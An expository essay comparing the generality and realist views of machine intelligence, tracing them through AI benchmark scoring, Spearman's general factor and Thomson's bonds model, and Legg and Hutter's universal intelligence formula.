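# Generality and realism: two conceptions of machine intelligence and how each would have systems evaluated

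## Two answers to the question of what makes a machine intelligent

Generality and realism are two views of what it means to call a machine intelligent. On the generality view, a machine is intelligent because it succeeds at a wide range of tasks, and the only things to measure are how wide that range is and how well the machine does across it. On the realist view, intelligence is an inner property that explains the machine's successes and that tests can only estimate. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) seldom say which view they hold, but their choice shows in the tests they build and in what they conclude from the scores.

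Much of the current argument concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train them to predict the next word of a text, and the resulting systems can translate, do algebra and write computer programs. Someone who holds the generality view would say that doing well at these tasks, and at most others people give it, makes such a model intelligent. A realist would point to the same performance but say that the model's intelligence explains it.

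### Scores, averages and what might lie behind them

A *benchmark* is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems: a thousand algebra problems, say, with one point for each correct answer. Suppose that three systems take four benchmarks, with these results in per cent (the numbers are invented):

| System | Algebra | Translation | Programming | Floor plans | Average |
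|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85 | 80 | 75 | 80 | 80 |
| B | 95 | 90 | 95 | 40 | 80 |
| C | 45 | 40 | 35 | 40 | 40 |

The last column weights the four tasks equally, but other weights are possible. The average depends on the *task distribution*, which is a population of tasks together with weights for how much each one counts. An architect's office might give half the weight to floor plans and split the rest equally among the other three tasks. A would still score 80, but B would fall to 67. We can't say which average is right until someone specifies the population of tasks it is supposed to describe.

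*Correlation* measures how closely two columns move together, on a scale from −1 (one rises exactly as the other falls) to 1 (they rise and fall in exact step). Algebra and translation correlate at 1 here, since every system does five points worse at translation. Algebra and programming correlate at 0.99, algebra and floor plans at only 0.33. All six pairs of tasks correlate positively, a pattern that psychologists call a positive manifold and that Charles Spearman, who found it in human test scores, put down to a single general factor. (Three systems are of course far too few for real statistics. They are enough to show the arithmetic.)

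Because the columns overlap so much, one number can summarize most of the table. The *first principal component* is the weighted sum of scores with the most variance, so it spreads the tested systems as far apart as possible. The squares of the weights must add up to one, because otherwise larger weights could increase the variance without limit. For this table the weights are 0.54 for algebra, 0.54 for translation, 0.62 for programming and 0.16 for floor plans, and the component accounts for 83 per cent of the variance. Floor plans get little weight because their scores do not follow the others. As a result, B, which ties with A on the plain average, scores about 17 points higher on the first principal component.

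A *latent variable* is a quantity that nobody observes and that researchers infer from the pattern of observed scores, much as a doctor infers an infection from a fever and a blood count. The first principal component is only arithmetic on the scores, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) gives a reason to hesitate before treating it as a measurement of a latent variable called intelligence. A language model's size (the number of values adjusted during training) predicts its scores so strongly that the first component tends to be a stand-in for size. Size is real and helps explain the scores, but few people would say it is what they mean by intelligence.

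This raises a worry about *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures what its makers claim it does. One way to check this is to compare rankings. Two reasoning benchmarks should rank systems in much the same order, and a reasoning benchmark should agree less with a knowledge benchmark. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that capability benchmarks often fail the second part of this check, because rankings agreed about as strongly across different capabilities as within the same one. The rankings from one benchmark presented as a measure of social bias were closer to those from the reasoning benchmarks than to those from the other bias benchmarks.

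A realist could take that result as a sign of one ability behind all the capability scores, but one would also expect it if size drove them all. Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks with a similar format sometimes agree more than benchmarks with a similar subject. The result is strong evidence against trusting the labels on benchmarks, but much weaker evidence for a general intelligence.

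### One average, and a fifth task

Write *f*(*t*) for a system's score on task *t*. On the generality view, to evaluate the system is to average *f*(*t*) over the task distribution. The realist does the same sum and adds a claim about where the scores come from. In the notation of Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, slightly simplified, the claim is that

*f*(*t*) = *g*<sub>*t*</sub>(*I*),

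where *I* is the system's intelligence and *g*<sub>*t*</sub> is a rule that turns intelligence into a score on task *t*. Putting the right-hand side in place of the left cannot change the average. System A gets 80 either way, so the average cannot decide between the two views.

The two conceptions differ over a fifth task, such as summarising contracts, on which nobody has tested A, B or C. A proponent of generality has to ask how the four original tasks were chosen. If they were drawn at random from the task distribution, a system's average score on them estimates its average over the whole distribution, but four tasks are far too small a sample. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, guarantees with 95 per cent confidence only that the true figure lies within 68 points of the observed one. With 400 tasks the margin shrinks to 7 points. Even a perfect estimate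 of the average would not show how well a system summarises contracts.

The realist can go further and infer that A, having done well at four rather different things, probably has a good deal of intelligence, and so will probably summarise contracts well, and better than C. People reason about one another this way, and Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, explains why it works for people and may not for machines. No one is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it using a general ability that could also be used to learn other things. But a programmer can give a machine skill at chess without giving it any such ability. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, raise the same problem for IQ tests: a computer could get a respectable score using a bundle of special routines for shape patterns, number series and verbal analogies,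 and be nearly useless at anything else. The realist must therefore also assume that the systems used *I* to reach their scores, which the table does not show.

B scored 40 on floor plans. A score of 90 would have given it an average of 92.5, so the failure lowered its average by 12.5 points. To someone who cares only about breadth, the failure matters only for this effect on the average, which would be larger if the weights favoured the tasks architects do. A realist also has to explain why B did so much worse on floor plans than on the other tests. Perhaps reading floor plans depends more on vision than on intelligence, and the low score should not count for much. Or perhaps B met the algebra and programming questions during training, and the high scores overstate its intelligence. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications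 on AI Research*, observe that realists tend to treat failures as engineering problems that more training will fix. Sometimes that is correct, but a realist who always picks the explanation that protects the high estimate of B's intelligence is no longer testing that estimate.

For the same reason, the two views differ on whether looking inside a system can change its evaluation. Someone who holds the generality view may have good practical reasons to look, such as predicting what will happen when the tasks change, but what they find will not alter the grade the system has already earned on the tasks. A realist may revise the evaluation after looking inside. If B turns out to answer from stored copies of the test questions, the realist will conclude that it lacks the property, whatever its scores.

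### Real, single, and testable

People often confuse three separate questions: whether intelligence is real, whether it is one thing, and whether a fixed test can capture it. Realism claims only that intelligence is real. In the equation above, *I* can be a single number or a list of several. A realist could believe in one capacity for language and symbols and another for space, and B's scores would fit that belief fairly well. Someone could also rank systems by a single number, such as the plain average of their scores, without believing that the number reflects any real capacity.

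*Pluralism* is the view that there are many kinds of intelligence, which no single scale can rank. Oldenburg and colleagues use the example of desert ants, which get home by keeping track of the distances and directions they have travelled. This method suits featureless ground but would work poorly in a forest, where landmarks are more useful. A pluralist sees no sense in asking whether the ant or the forest animal is the more intelligent navigator. A pluralist would therefore remove the invented table's last column, which a proponent of generality wants to keep.

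Oldenburg and colleagues use "realism" for the belief that intelligence is both real and single, though they grant that the two claims can be separated. Their paper uses Legg and Hutter's well-known definition of intelligence, an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", to illustrate realism, while the paper by Dhar and colleagues, written by the same three people, uses it to illustrate generality. Using "realism" only for the claim that intelligence is real avoids this confusion.

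*Stability* is the assumption that a fixed set of tasks can go on representing intelligence or capability. In the magazine article *The Reliability of Intelligence Tests*, the journalist Walter Lippmann (1922) doubted this assumption for human beings. He imagined a committee of sports experts ordered to devise tests, no longer than an hour, that would measure the true athletic capacity of all men for the whole of their careers. Machines add another difficulty, because their developers can design them to do well on the test. Chollet points to Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, where winning models are often so specialised for the contest that nobody can use them on the real problem behind it. A realist can accept this, because the property may be real even if every fixed test eventually stops measuring it.

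*Operationalism* avoids all three questions by defining intelligence as whatever the test measures. Its slogan, "Intelligence is what the tests test," comes from *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923), by the psychologist Edwin Boring. A strict operationalist cannot ask whether a test of intelligence is a good one, because whatever it measures is intelligence by definition. Two different tests would define two different things. The generality view also does without hidden properties, but on that view test results can mislead, because the four benchmarks are a sample from a larger population of tasks.

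Boring himself offered the definition only as a starting point, to last "until further scientific observation allows us to extend the definition". Later in the same article he wrote much as a realist would, describing intelligence as a common factor in many abilities and comparing it to power in physics, which can be observed only through some machine that uses it.

### Two founders, and four questions

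The two founders of AI usually cited on this subject fit these categories loosely. Marvin Minsky defined AI, in 1968 according to Chollet, as the science of making machines do things that would require intelligence if people did them. This definition focuses on tasks, but it relies on the idea of human intelligence without explaining it.

John McCarthy gave a lecture on generality in 1971 but could not write it up to his satisfaction, and he published a new version, *Generality in Artificial Intelligence*, only in 1987. In it he complained that AI programs had obviously "suffered from a lack of generality" since at least 1958. A small addition to the idea of a program often meant rewriting the program from the start. Nobody knew how to build a general store of common-sense knowledge (what happens when objects move, how buying and selling work) that any program could consult. Dhar and colleagues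 trace the generality view back to McCarthy, and he did want methods that would not depend on one narrow domain. But he was writing about how to construct programs and represent knowledge, and he did not propose averaging scores over a population of tasks.

A remark by Masum and colleagues, which Legg and Hutter quote, is a closer match: "doing well at a broad range of tasks is an empirical definition of 'intelligence'." Legg and Hutter objected that this left the hardest part undone, because someone still has to decide which tasks belong in the range and how much each one matters.

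That objection applies to any evaluation of machine intelligence, whichever view its makers hold, and it leads to four questions that one can put to each:

1. Which tasks does the evaluation set?
2. How does it combine the scores? For B, the answer decides whether it ties with A, loses to it or beats it.
3. What do the evaluators infer about tasks that they did not set?
4. What result would count against that inference? For the invented table, it would be a run of new systems that did well on all four tasks and then failed at contracts.

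## Human intelligence tests: one common cause or many overlapping abilities

Psychologists have inferred a general ability from sets of test scores since 1904, when Charles Spearman published *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*. He wanted to know whether children who are quick at lessons are also quick at other things, even tasks as simple as telling two musical notes apart, and if so, why.

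### Spearman's schoolchildren

His first group was the 24 oldest children of a village school in Berkshire. He measured the smallest difference each child could detect in pitch, weight and shade. To assess intelligence, he used three rankings. The teachers ranked the children for cleverness at lessons, and the oldest children provided two rankings of their schoolmates' common sense outside school. The correlations between these rankings and the sensory scores averaged 0.38.

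Spearman thought this figure too low, because random errors of measurement weaken any correlation. To correct it, he divided by a quantity that depends on how well the rankings agreed with one another (0.55) and how well the sensory tests did (0.25):

0.38 / √(0.55 × 0.25) ≈ 1.

So whatever the rankings had in common appeared to be the same thing the sensory tests had in common, and he called it general intelligence. The calculation is fragile because it used only 24 children. If the sensory tests had correlated with each other at 0.35, a change that chance could easily produce in so small a group, the result would have been 0.87.

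He got better data from a preparatory school that mostly trained boys for Harrow. He had their examination results, adjusted for age, and tested 33 of them on pitch. The pitch and music figures below cover only the 22 who took music lessons.

| | Classics | French | English | Maths | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | – | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | 0.83 | – | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
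| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | – | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Maths | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | – | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | – | 0.40 |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 | – |

Every correlation is positive. Spearman also noticed that the figures almost never rise along a row or down a column, a pattern he called a hierarchy. The exception is maths, which correlates more with music than with pitch. To explain the hierarchy, he proposed that every activity draws on one common function and on something specific to itself, in varying proportions. After correcting for error, he put the correlation with the common function at 0.99 for classics, 0.86 for maths, 0.70 for music and 0.44 for judging weights. His statement of the theory left some room for doubt, though, because it attributed the correlations to "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)".

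### What one common factor predicts

Let *g* be a person's level of the common factor (it has nothing to do with the scoring rule *g*<sub>*t*</sub> in the earlier equation), and let *s*<sub>*i*</sub> be whatever is specific to test *i*. The person's score on test *i* is then

*z*<sub>*i*</sub> = λ<sub>*i*</sub>*g* + *s*<sub>*i*</sub>,

where λ<sub>*i*</sub>, the test's *loading*, gives the strength of the link between the score and *g*. Put *g* and all the scores on a scale with mean 0 and variance 1, and assume that the specific parts are unrelated to *g* and to each other. Two tests then have nothing in common except *g*, and their correlation is the product of their loadings, *r*<sub>*ij*</sub> = λ<sub>*i*</sub>λ<sub>*j*</sub>.

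Take any four tests. Multiplying *r*<sub>12</sub> by *r*<sub>34</sub> gives λ<sub>1</sub>λ<sub>2</sub>λ<sub>3</sub>λ<sub>4</sub>, and multiplying *r*<sub>13</sub> by *r*<sub>24</sub> gives the same four loadings in a different order. Therefore

*r*<sub>12</sub>*r*<sub>34</sub> − *r*<sub>13</sub>*r*<sub>24</sub> = 0.

Psychologists call the left-hand side a *tetrad*. Spearman came to calculate tetrads throughout his correlation tables, and he took values near zero as the sign of a general factor (Tredoux, 2025, *A Gaggle of g's*).

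His 1904 table passes this test for some sets of four measures and does less well for others. For classics, French, English and music, the three ways of pairing the measures give products of 0.42, 0.44 and 0.42. For classics, English, maths and pitch, they give 0.35, 0.38 and 0.42. With so few boys, the differences among these last three products could be real or due to chance.

The prediction is much stronger than a positive manifold, as the psychologist Eric Turkheimer pointed out in the online magazine Cato Unbound (2007). Suppose two verbal tests correlate at 0.8, as do two spatial tests, and each verbal test correlates with each spatial test at 0.3. All six correlations are positive, but a single factor cannot produce them, because it would make the products 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 equal. Turkheimer added that real ability tests have never fitted a single dimension. Spearman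 himself had found an example at the preparatory school, where the Latin exercises had something in common that the French ones lacked. He attributed this to the subjects being too similar and applied his general factor only to dissimilar ones.

### Thomson's dice

Godfrey Thomson accepted the hierarchy of correlations between mental tests but denied that it proved anything about a general factor. *A Hierarchy without a General Factor* (Thomson, 1916) uses dice to make the argument. Each die stands for one small influence on performance, and a boy's score on a test is the total of that test's dice. Tests with dice in common will correlate, because a high throw on a shared die raises both totals. One of Thomson's tests had 20 dice, another had 21, and they shared 5, so their correlation was 5/√(20 × 21), or 0.24.

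Spearman's theory can be imitated by giving all ten tests the same 19 dice and adding to each some dice of its own. The correlations between the tests then form a perfect hierarchy. Thomson's alternative used 145 dice, of which 109 belonged to one test each and 36 to several, but none to more than five. The correlations in his table differed from those in the perfect hierarchy by only 0.016 on average, and he estimated that an experimenter would need more than a thousand subjects to have any hope of telling the two apart.

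Thomson and his students then threw 5,220 dice, 145 for each of 36 imaginary boys. They applied the criterion Spearman was using at the time, which compared the columns of the table and gave 1 for a perfect hierarchy. The result was 1.04. Thomson wrote that, as far as the mathematics went, the existence of general ability was "an entirely open question".

Thomson had arranged the overlaps by hand, which was a weakness. He replied that the arrangement was part of the example, which showed that Spearman's criterion could give a false positive. That is correct, but Spearman could still ask why the human mind would be arranged in the same way. By 1920 Thomson had answered this too, by leaving the arrangement to chance.

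### The derivation with random bonds

Suppose the mind contains a large number *N* of small, independent abilities. Thomson called them *bonds* and left open what they were. Some might be inherited and others acquired through education. People differ in how much they have of each bond, with variance 1. Test *i* uses any given bond with probability *p*<sub>*i*</sub>, so a test that tends to use more bonds has a larger *p*.

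1. Test *i* uses about *p*<sub>*i*</sub>*N* bonds, and a person's score is their sum. The bonds are independent, so their variances add up, and the variance of the score is *p*<sub>*i*</sub>*N*.
2. Tests *i* and *j* draw their bonds independently. The chance that both use a given bond is *p*<sub>*i*</sub>*p*<sub>*j*</sub>, so they share about *p*<sub>*i*</sub>*p*<sub>*j*</sub>*N* bonds.
3. Only the shared bonds make the two scores rise and fall together. Each contributes 1 to the covariance (the unscaled form of correlation), which is therefore *p*<sub>*i*</sub>*p*<sub>*j*</sub>*N*.
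4. The correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the variances:

*r*<sub>*ij*</sub> = *p*<sub>*i*</sub>*p*<sub>*j*</sub>*N* / √(*p*<sub>*i*</sub>*N* × *p*<sub>*j*</sub>*N*) = √(*p*<sub>*i*</sub>*p*<sub>*j*</sub>).

The number of bonds cancels out. For four tests, *r*<sub>12</sub>*r*<sub>34</sub> and *r*<sub>13</sub>*r*<sub>24</sub> both equal √(*p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub>*p*<sub>3</sub>*p*<sub>4</sub>), so the tetrad difference between them is zero, as in Spearman's model.

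Let the four shares be 0.81, 0.64, 0.49 and 0.36. Out of 1,000 bonds the first test uses about 810 and the second 640. They have about 518 in common, and 518/√(810 × 640) is 0.72. All six correlations look like this:

| | Test 2 (*p* = 0.64) | Test 3 (*p* = 0.49) | Test 4 (*p* = 0.36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 (*p* = 0.81) | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Test 2 | – | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Test 3 | – | – | 0.42 |

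The products 0.72 × 0.42, 0.63 × 0.48 and 0.54 × 0.56 all equal 0.3024. The same six correlations appear near the start of Thomson (1951), *The Factorial Analysis of Human Ability*, in a table that illustrates Spearman's theory. Under that theory, the loadings are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the square roots of the four shares.

About 91 of the 1,000 bonds will appear in all four tests by chance, but the result does not depend on them. If ten tests each draw half of the bonds, only about one bond in a thousand appears in all ten, but every pair of tests still correlates at 0.5.

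The formula describes averages, so any particular draw will differ from it slightly, but with enough bonds the difference becomes as small as one likes. The statistician Cosma Shalizi therefore concludes in *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) that correlations cannot distinguish the two models. He suggests, as an idea for someone to work on, that the way the scores are distributed might. If a few factors produce the scores on many tests, then apart from noise the scores should lie on a flat surface with as many dimensions as there are factors, whereas a large stock of bonds implies no such restriction.

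Tredoux instead objects that Thomson has only divided *g* into pieces. Any bond can contribute to any test, so each bond is already a part of general ability, and the shares are in effect loadings. He thinks the tetrads vanish mainly because Thomson assumed a pool that all tests can draw on, rather than because of chance. The algebra supports much of this. A person's total over all the bonds correlates with test *i* at √*p*<sub>*i*</sub>, exactly as *g* would. If the mind had separate pools of verbal and spatial bonds, the tetrads would no longer vanish.

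But the total is only a sum and has no effect on anything in the model. If a child learns a skill that three tests use, only those three scores rise. In Spearman's model, an increase in *g* raises every score in proportion to its loading. The models differ on what happens when something changes a person's abilities, which correlations from a single round of testing cannot show.

### Abilities that help each other, and abilities that get in the way

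Van der Maas and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, proposed that the correlations arise as children grow up. Their theory is called *mutualism*. A child with a large vocabulary finds it easier to remember what people say, and a good memory in turn makes it easier to learn words. In the simplest case there are two abilities, and each ends up at a level set by its own limit, *K*, plus some fraction *M* of the level of the other:

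*x*<sub>1</sub> = *K*<sub>1</sub> + *Mx*<sub>2</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> = *K*<sub>2</sub> + *Mx*<sub>1</sub>.

Solving the two equations gives *x*<sub>1</sub> = (*K*<sub>1</sub> + *MK*<sub>2</sub>)/(1 − *M*²), and swapping the limits gives *x*<sub>2</sub>. Each ability therefore depends on both limits. If the limits are unrelated and vary equally from child to child, the abilities correlate at 2*M*/(1 + *M*²), which is 0 when there is no mutual help and 0.8 when *M* is 0.5. With four abilities, each helping the other three at a strength of 0.2, every pair correlates at 0.67. Equal correlations always satisfy the tetrad equation, so mutualism can also pass Spearman's test without a general ability at the start or a shared stock of bonds.

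In *Process Overlap Theory*, Kovacs and Conway (2016) gave a larger role to *executive processes*, which control attention and hold information in mind. Most reasoning tests need these processes, along with verbal, spatial or other skills that only some tests need. In Thomson's model, bonds add up, so a strong one can make up for a weak one. Kovacs and Conway instead treated executive processes as a bottleneck. As a rough illustration, suppose a person solves a verbal puzzle only if an executive step and a verbal step both succeed, with chances of 0.5 and 0.9. The person's overall chance is 0.45, and perfecting the verbal step would raise it only to 0.5. If the executive step's chance were 0.9, the same improvement would raise the overall chance from 0.81 to 0.9. The theory predicts that the tests that rely most on executive processes will have the highest loadings, and that scores will correlate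 more strongly among people whose executive processes are weak.

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) distinguishes psychometric *g* from psychological *g*. Psychometric *g* is the first principal component of a battery of tests, which in people usually accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variance. Psychological *g* is a single capacity that causes the tests to correlate. The bonds, mutualism and process overlap theories are compatible with psychometric *g*, but none of them includes psychological *g*. Spearman believed in both, and according to Science News' *Essence of g* he thought of psychological *g* as a kind of "mental energy".

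### Evidence for a real general ability

Realists about *g* have a good deal of evidence, beginning with how regularly the same hierarchy of abilities appears. Carroll (1993), in *Human Cognitive Abilities*, reanalysed more than 460 sets of test data and repeatedly found much the same three levels: many narrow abilities at the bottom, a handful of broad ones such as fluid reasoning and acquired knowledge above them, and *g* at the top. *Introduction to the Special Section on Cognitive Abilities* (2004) reports that researchers widely agree on this arrangement.

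The hierarchy accounts for the failed tetrads by adding broad abilities, which explain what verbal tests, for example, share only with one another. It also makes *g* harder to refute. Results from just four tests could refute Spearman's original model, but a researcher who can add a broad ability wherever a tetrad fails loses that check. And as long as the broad abilities correlate positively, the analysis will produce a general factor at the top of the hierarchy.

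A second piece of evidence concerns the choice of tests. If *g* were a by-product of one battery of tests, another battery should yield a different *g*. Johnson and colleagues (2004), in *Just One g*, gave three separately designed batteries to 436 adults and found that the three general factors correlated at 0.99 or above. These correlations are between fitted factors, which exclude the noise of individual tests, so they are higher than correlations between total scores would be. The result is a serious problem for an operationalist, who has to say that the three batteries measure three different things.

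This is much less of a difficulty for Thomson. Suppose two batteries contain 20 tests each, and every test draws half of the bonds at random. The two total scores then correlate at 0.95, because so many draws cover the pool of bonds fairly evenly. Jensen, who defended *g*, wrote in *g: Artifact or Reality?* (1986) that it correlates highly across quite different batteries if the tests are fairly numerous and varied. The bonds model implies the same condition. In *Measuring mental capacity*, Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary (2013) developed a way to measure an individual's ability under the bonds model, and likewise found the model statistically indistinguishable from Spearman's.

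The most practically important finding is that *g* predicts life outcomes, among which Krakauer lists job performance, educational attainment and health. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, also reports that about half of the variance in measured intelligence is stable from age 11 to about 80. Such results show that the tests measure more than skill at tests. They do not show that *g* is a single cause, because a sum of many bonds can predict just as well. Performance in a job that called on a quarter of the bonds would correlate at 0.5 with a person's total. The special-section introduction also notes that specific abilities improve long-range forecasts, so *g* alone omits some information useful for prediction.

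### What it takes to be a realist about a latent variable

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, asked what people commit to when they treat a latent variable as real. One commitment is that the variable exists whether or not anyone measures it. Testers speak of estimating a person's ability and of the error in the estimate, and an estimate can be wrong only if there is a true value.

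The other commitment is that causation must run from the variable to the scores. With socio-economic status, it runs the other way. Researchers combine income, education and occupation into one figure, so losing a job lowers the figure. They can fit a common factor to income and education as easily as to test scores, so the fit alone does not show whether the factor is a cause or a summary.

Someone could accept both commitments and still draw the wrong conclusion about individuals. Nearly all of the evidence for *g* comes from comparing many people at one time. This evidence can support the claim that differences in *g* cause differences in scores, but it does not by itself establish that *g* is a mechanism inside each person that produces that person's answers. Similarly, accidents and disease are the main reason people differ in how many legs they have, but they do not explain how anyone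 comes to have legs.

A correlation between people can be reversed within each person. Children with more time to study may do better at both French and maths, so the two subjects correlate positively across a school. But each child may have to take any extra hour for French from maths, and that child's marks in the two subjects will then move in opposite directions from week to week. Two people may also reach the same score differently, one by picturing the problem and the other by reciting a rule. Borsboom and colleagues concluded that claims about what happens within a person need evidence from within persons, such as repeated tests of the same individual. The structure within a person might match the structure between people, differ from one individual to the next, or not show up at all because the variable hardly changes in a lifetime.

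### Instructions for a tester

Someone who believes that *g* is a cause should choose tests for their loadings on *g*. The tests' content matters little, except that it should vary so that the parts of the scores specific to each test cancel out. Each score should be weighted by how closely it follows *g*. For the four tests with loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the best estimate of *g* gives the first test 51 per cent of the total weight and the last only 10 per cent. A poor result on the last test does not matter much, since most of its variance has nothing to do with *g*. If the estimate is high, the tester may expect good performance on any new task with a high loading. It would count against the theory if teaching lastingly raised *g* but did not raise scores on some highly loaded tests.

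If *g* is a summary of many bonds, the tester should choose tests that resemble the tasks that matter. The weights depend on the purpose, and the fourth test might deserve most of the weight if it resembles the job in question. The tester should then report a low score on that test as a gap. Scores on a broad battery still help predict performance on a new task, but only to the extent that the task draws on the same bonds. A very unfamiliar kind of task needs a new test.

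Mutualism adds a reason to test children more than once, because correlations between abilities should develop with age and helping a child with one ability should gradually improve the others. Process overlap theory implies that testers should measure executive processes separately, because two people can fail the same verbal puzzle for different reasons. Vocabulary lessons would help someone who didn't know the words much more than someone whose executive processes were weak.

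Thomson continued to work with tests. He had won a scholarship to a secondary school at thirteen, and he wrote that he had spent much of his life trying to reduce the role of chance in choosing such pupils. For that purpose, the scores only need to predict how children will do at school. A teacher who wants to raise the scores also needs to know whether there is one thing to improve, as there would be if *g* is a single cause, or possibly thousands, as Thomson's view implies.

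## Legg and Hutter's formula: intelligence as average success over all environments

Tests designed for people assume a lot about the test-taker, including the ability to read the questions. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted a definition of intelligence that would apply equally to a fly, a chess computer or a machine not yet built. They began by surveying about seventy definitions from psychologists and AI researchers, according to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011).

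Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, quote ten of the psychologists' definitions and find three ideas in them. Intelligence belongs to an individual dealing with some environment. It has to do with success, so there must be a goal. And because the definitions stress learning and adapting, the individual can't know the environment fully in advance. Legg and Hutter combine these ideas in the sentence quoted earlier, that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They picked the ten because they were similar, so the sentence represents one popular view of intelligence and not a consensus of all seventy definitions. For example, they found Lewis Terman's "ability to carry on abstract thinking" of little use because abstract thinking would then have to be defined.

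### From the sentence to the formula

An *agent*, written π, is anything that acts, such as a program, an animal or a person pressing buttons. An *environment*, written μ, is whatever the agent acts on. On each turn, the environment sends an observation and a reward, a number from 0 to 1, and the agent replies with an action. The reward replaces instructions, since nobody can explain a goal to a dog or a simple program.

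In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, an agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and wins a dollar for each correct guess. With fair coins, the best strategy is always to guess one, which is right half the time. If each coin lands heads 80 per cent of the time, two heads come up in 64 per cent of tosses and one head in 32 per cent. An agent that keeps count will switch to guessing two.

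*V*<sub>μ</sub>(π) is the total reward that agent π is expected to collect in environment μ. Legg and Hutter include only environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1, so *V* always lies between 0 and 1. They could instead have discounted later rewards at a fixed rate, but any fixed rate limits how far ahead an agent needs to look, and a limit that suits noughts and crosses is too short for chess.

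*E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate. It includes chess and coin tossing, and it may include the physical universe, since nothing in known physics rules that out. *E* is infinite, so if all its members had the same weight, the weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter chose the weights using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Someone taking an IQ test might be asked for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, but the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6, 8 for *k* = 1 to 4, and then gives 58. The test rewards people for preferring the simpler rule. Legg and Hutter wanted their measure to do the same on average, so simple environments had to count for more than complex ones.

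Legg and Hutter measured simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, *K*(μ), the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a trillion coin tosses almost always have high complexity because no program much shorter than the list itself can print them. The weight of an environment is 2<sup>−*K*(μ)</sup>, which halves with every extra bit, so success in an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as equal success in one that takes 20. If no program is the beginning of another, the weights add up to at most 1.

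The *universal intelligence* of an agent, written Υ (upsilon), is then

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈*E*</sub> 2<sup>−*K*(μ)</sup> *V*<sub>μ</sub>(π).

In words: for every environment in *E*, multiply the agent's expected reward by the environment's weight, and add up the results.

A complex environment can be easy. It might contain an elaborate world but give the full reward whatever the agent does. An environment's weight depends only on the length of its description, not on how hard it is.

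Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low on this measure because it does superbly in one environment with a small weight and fails nearly everywhere else. Legg and Hutter compare it with a very simple learner that keeps a table of which actions have brought reward after which observations, and usually repeats the best one. The simple learner scores higher because a great many environments have some regularity that it can exploit.

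Looking ahead raises the score further. In another of their examples, an agent at the bottom of a playground slide can rest for a small reward or climb for none. After climbing, it slides down for a large reward. Over two rounds, climbing and sliding yields more than five times the reward of resting twice. An agent that considers only the next reward will stay at the bottom unless it climbs by accident.

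The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier. It considers every environment consistent with what it has seen so far, weights each by its simplicity, and chooses the action with the greatest expected reward. No computer can run it. Legg and Hutter did not know how people would score, but they thought it possible that some learning algorithms would score higher than people, because so much of the human brain is specialised for the human senses.

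### Generality on a single scale

The formula depends only on an agent's behaviour. The symbol π stands for what the agent does after each possible history, so two agents that behave alike get the same score even if they work differently inside. Legg and Hutter call intelligence the *effect* of capacities such as reasoning and planning, and they allow that different capacities, including some that people lack, might have the same effect. Another researcher, R. R. Gudwin, wanted to examine a system's architecture as well as its behaviour. Legg and Hutter replied that their approach was to "not care whether an agent looks intelligent on the inside".

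This is the generality view in its purest form. *V*<sub>μ</sub>(π) is a score on a task, the weights make up a task distribution, and Υ is the weighted total. (Chollet later objected that a measure of success alone gives credit for skill that comes from built-in knowledge or long training.)

Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard nevertheless used the definition to illustrate realism in one paper and generality in another, and the realist reading has some support. The formula places every possible agent on one scale, so it would rank the desert ant against the forest animal, a comparison that a pluralist thinks makes no sense. An agent's Υ also does not depend on how anyone else performs, whereas an IQ score compares a person with other people.

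Legg and Hutter also treat Υ as something that tests can only estimate. They compare it with randomness. A sequence of digits can pass every statistical test for randomness and still follow a hidden rule, so if randomness were defined as passing those tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that counted as random. They would rather have a strong definition and imperfect tests. They quote with approval Jensen's remark that intelligence is a general factor running through all types of performance.

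That remark does not fit their formula, because a weighted sum of rewards cannot cause those rewards, just as a figure for socio-economic status cannot cause the income used to calculate it. Having a true value to estimate does not make Υ an inner property either, since a country's average income also has a true value. The single scale shows that Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as one thing, but it does not commit them to a property that explains an agent's success.

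### How the weights decide the ranking

Suppose there are only two environments, a maze and an auction, and two agents, A and B. A scores 0.9 in the maze and 0.1 in the auction, while B does the reverse. If the maze takes one bit to describe and the auction two, their weights are 0.5 and 0.25. A's total is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.475, and B's is 0.275. If the weights were swapped, the totals would be too.

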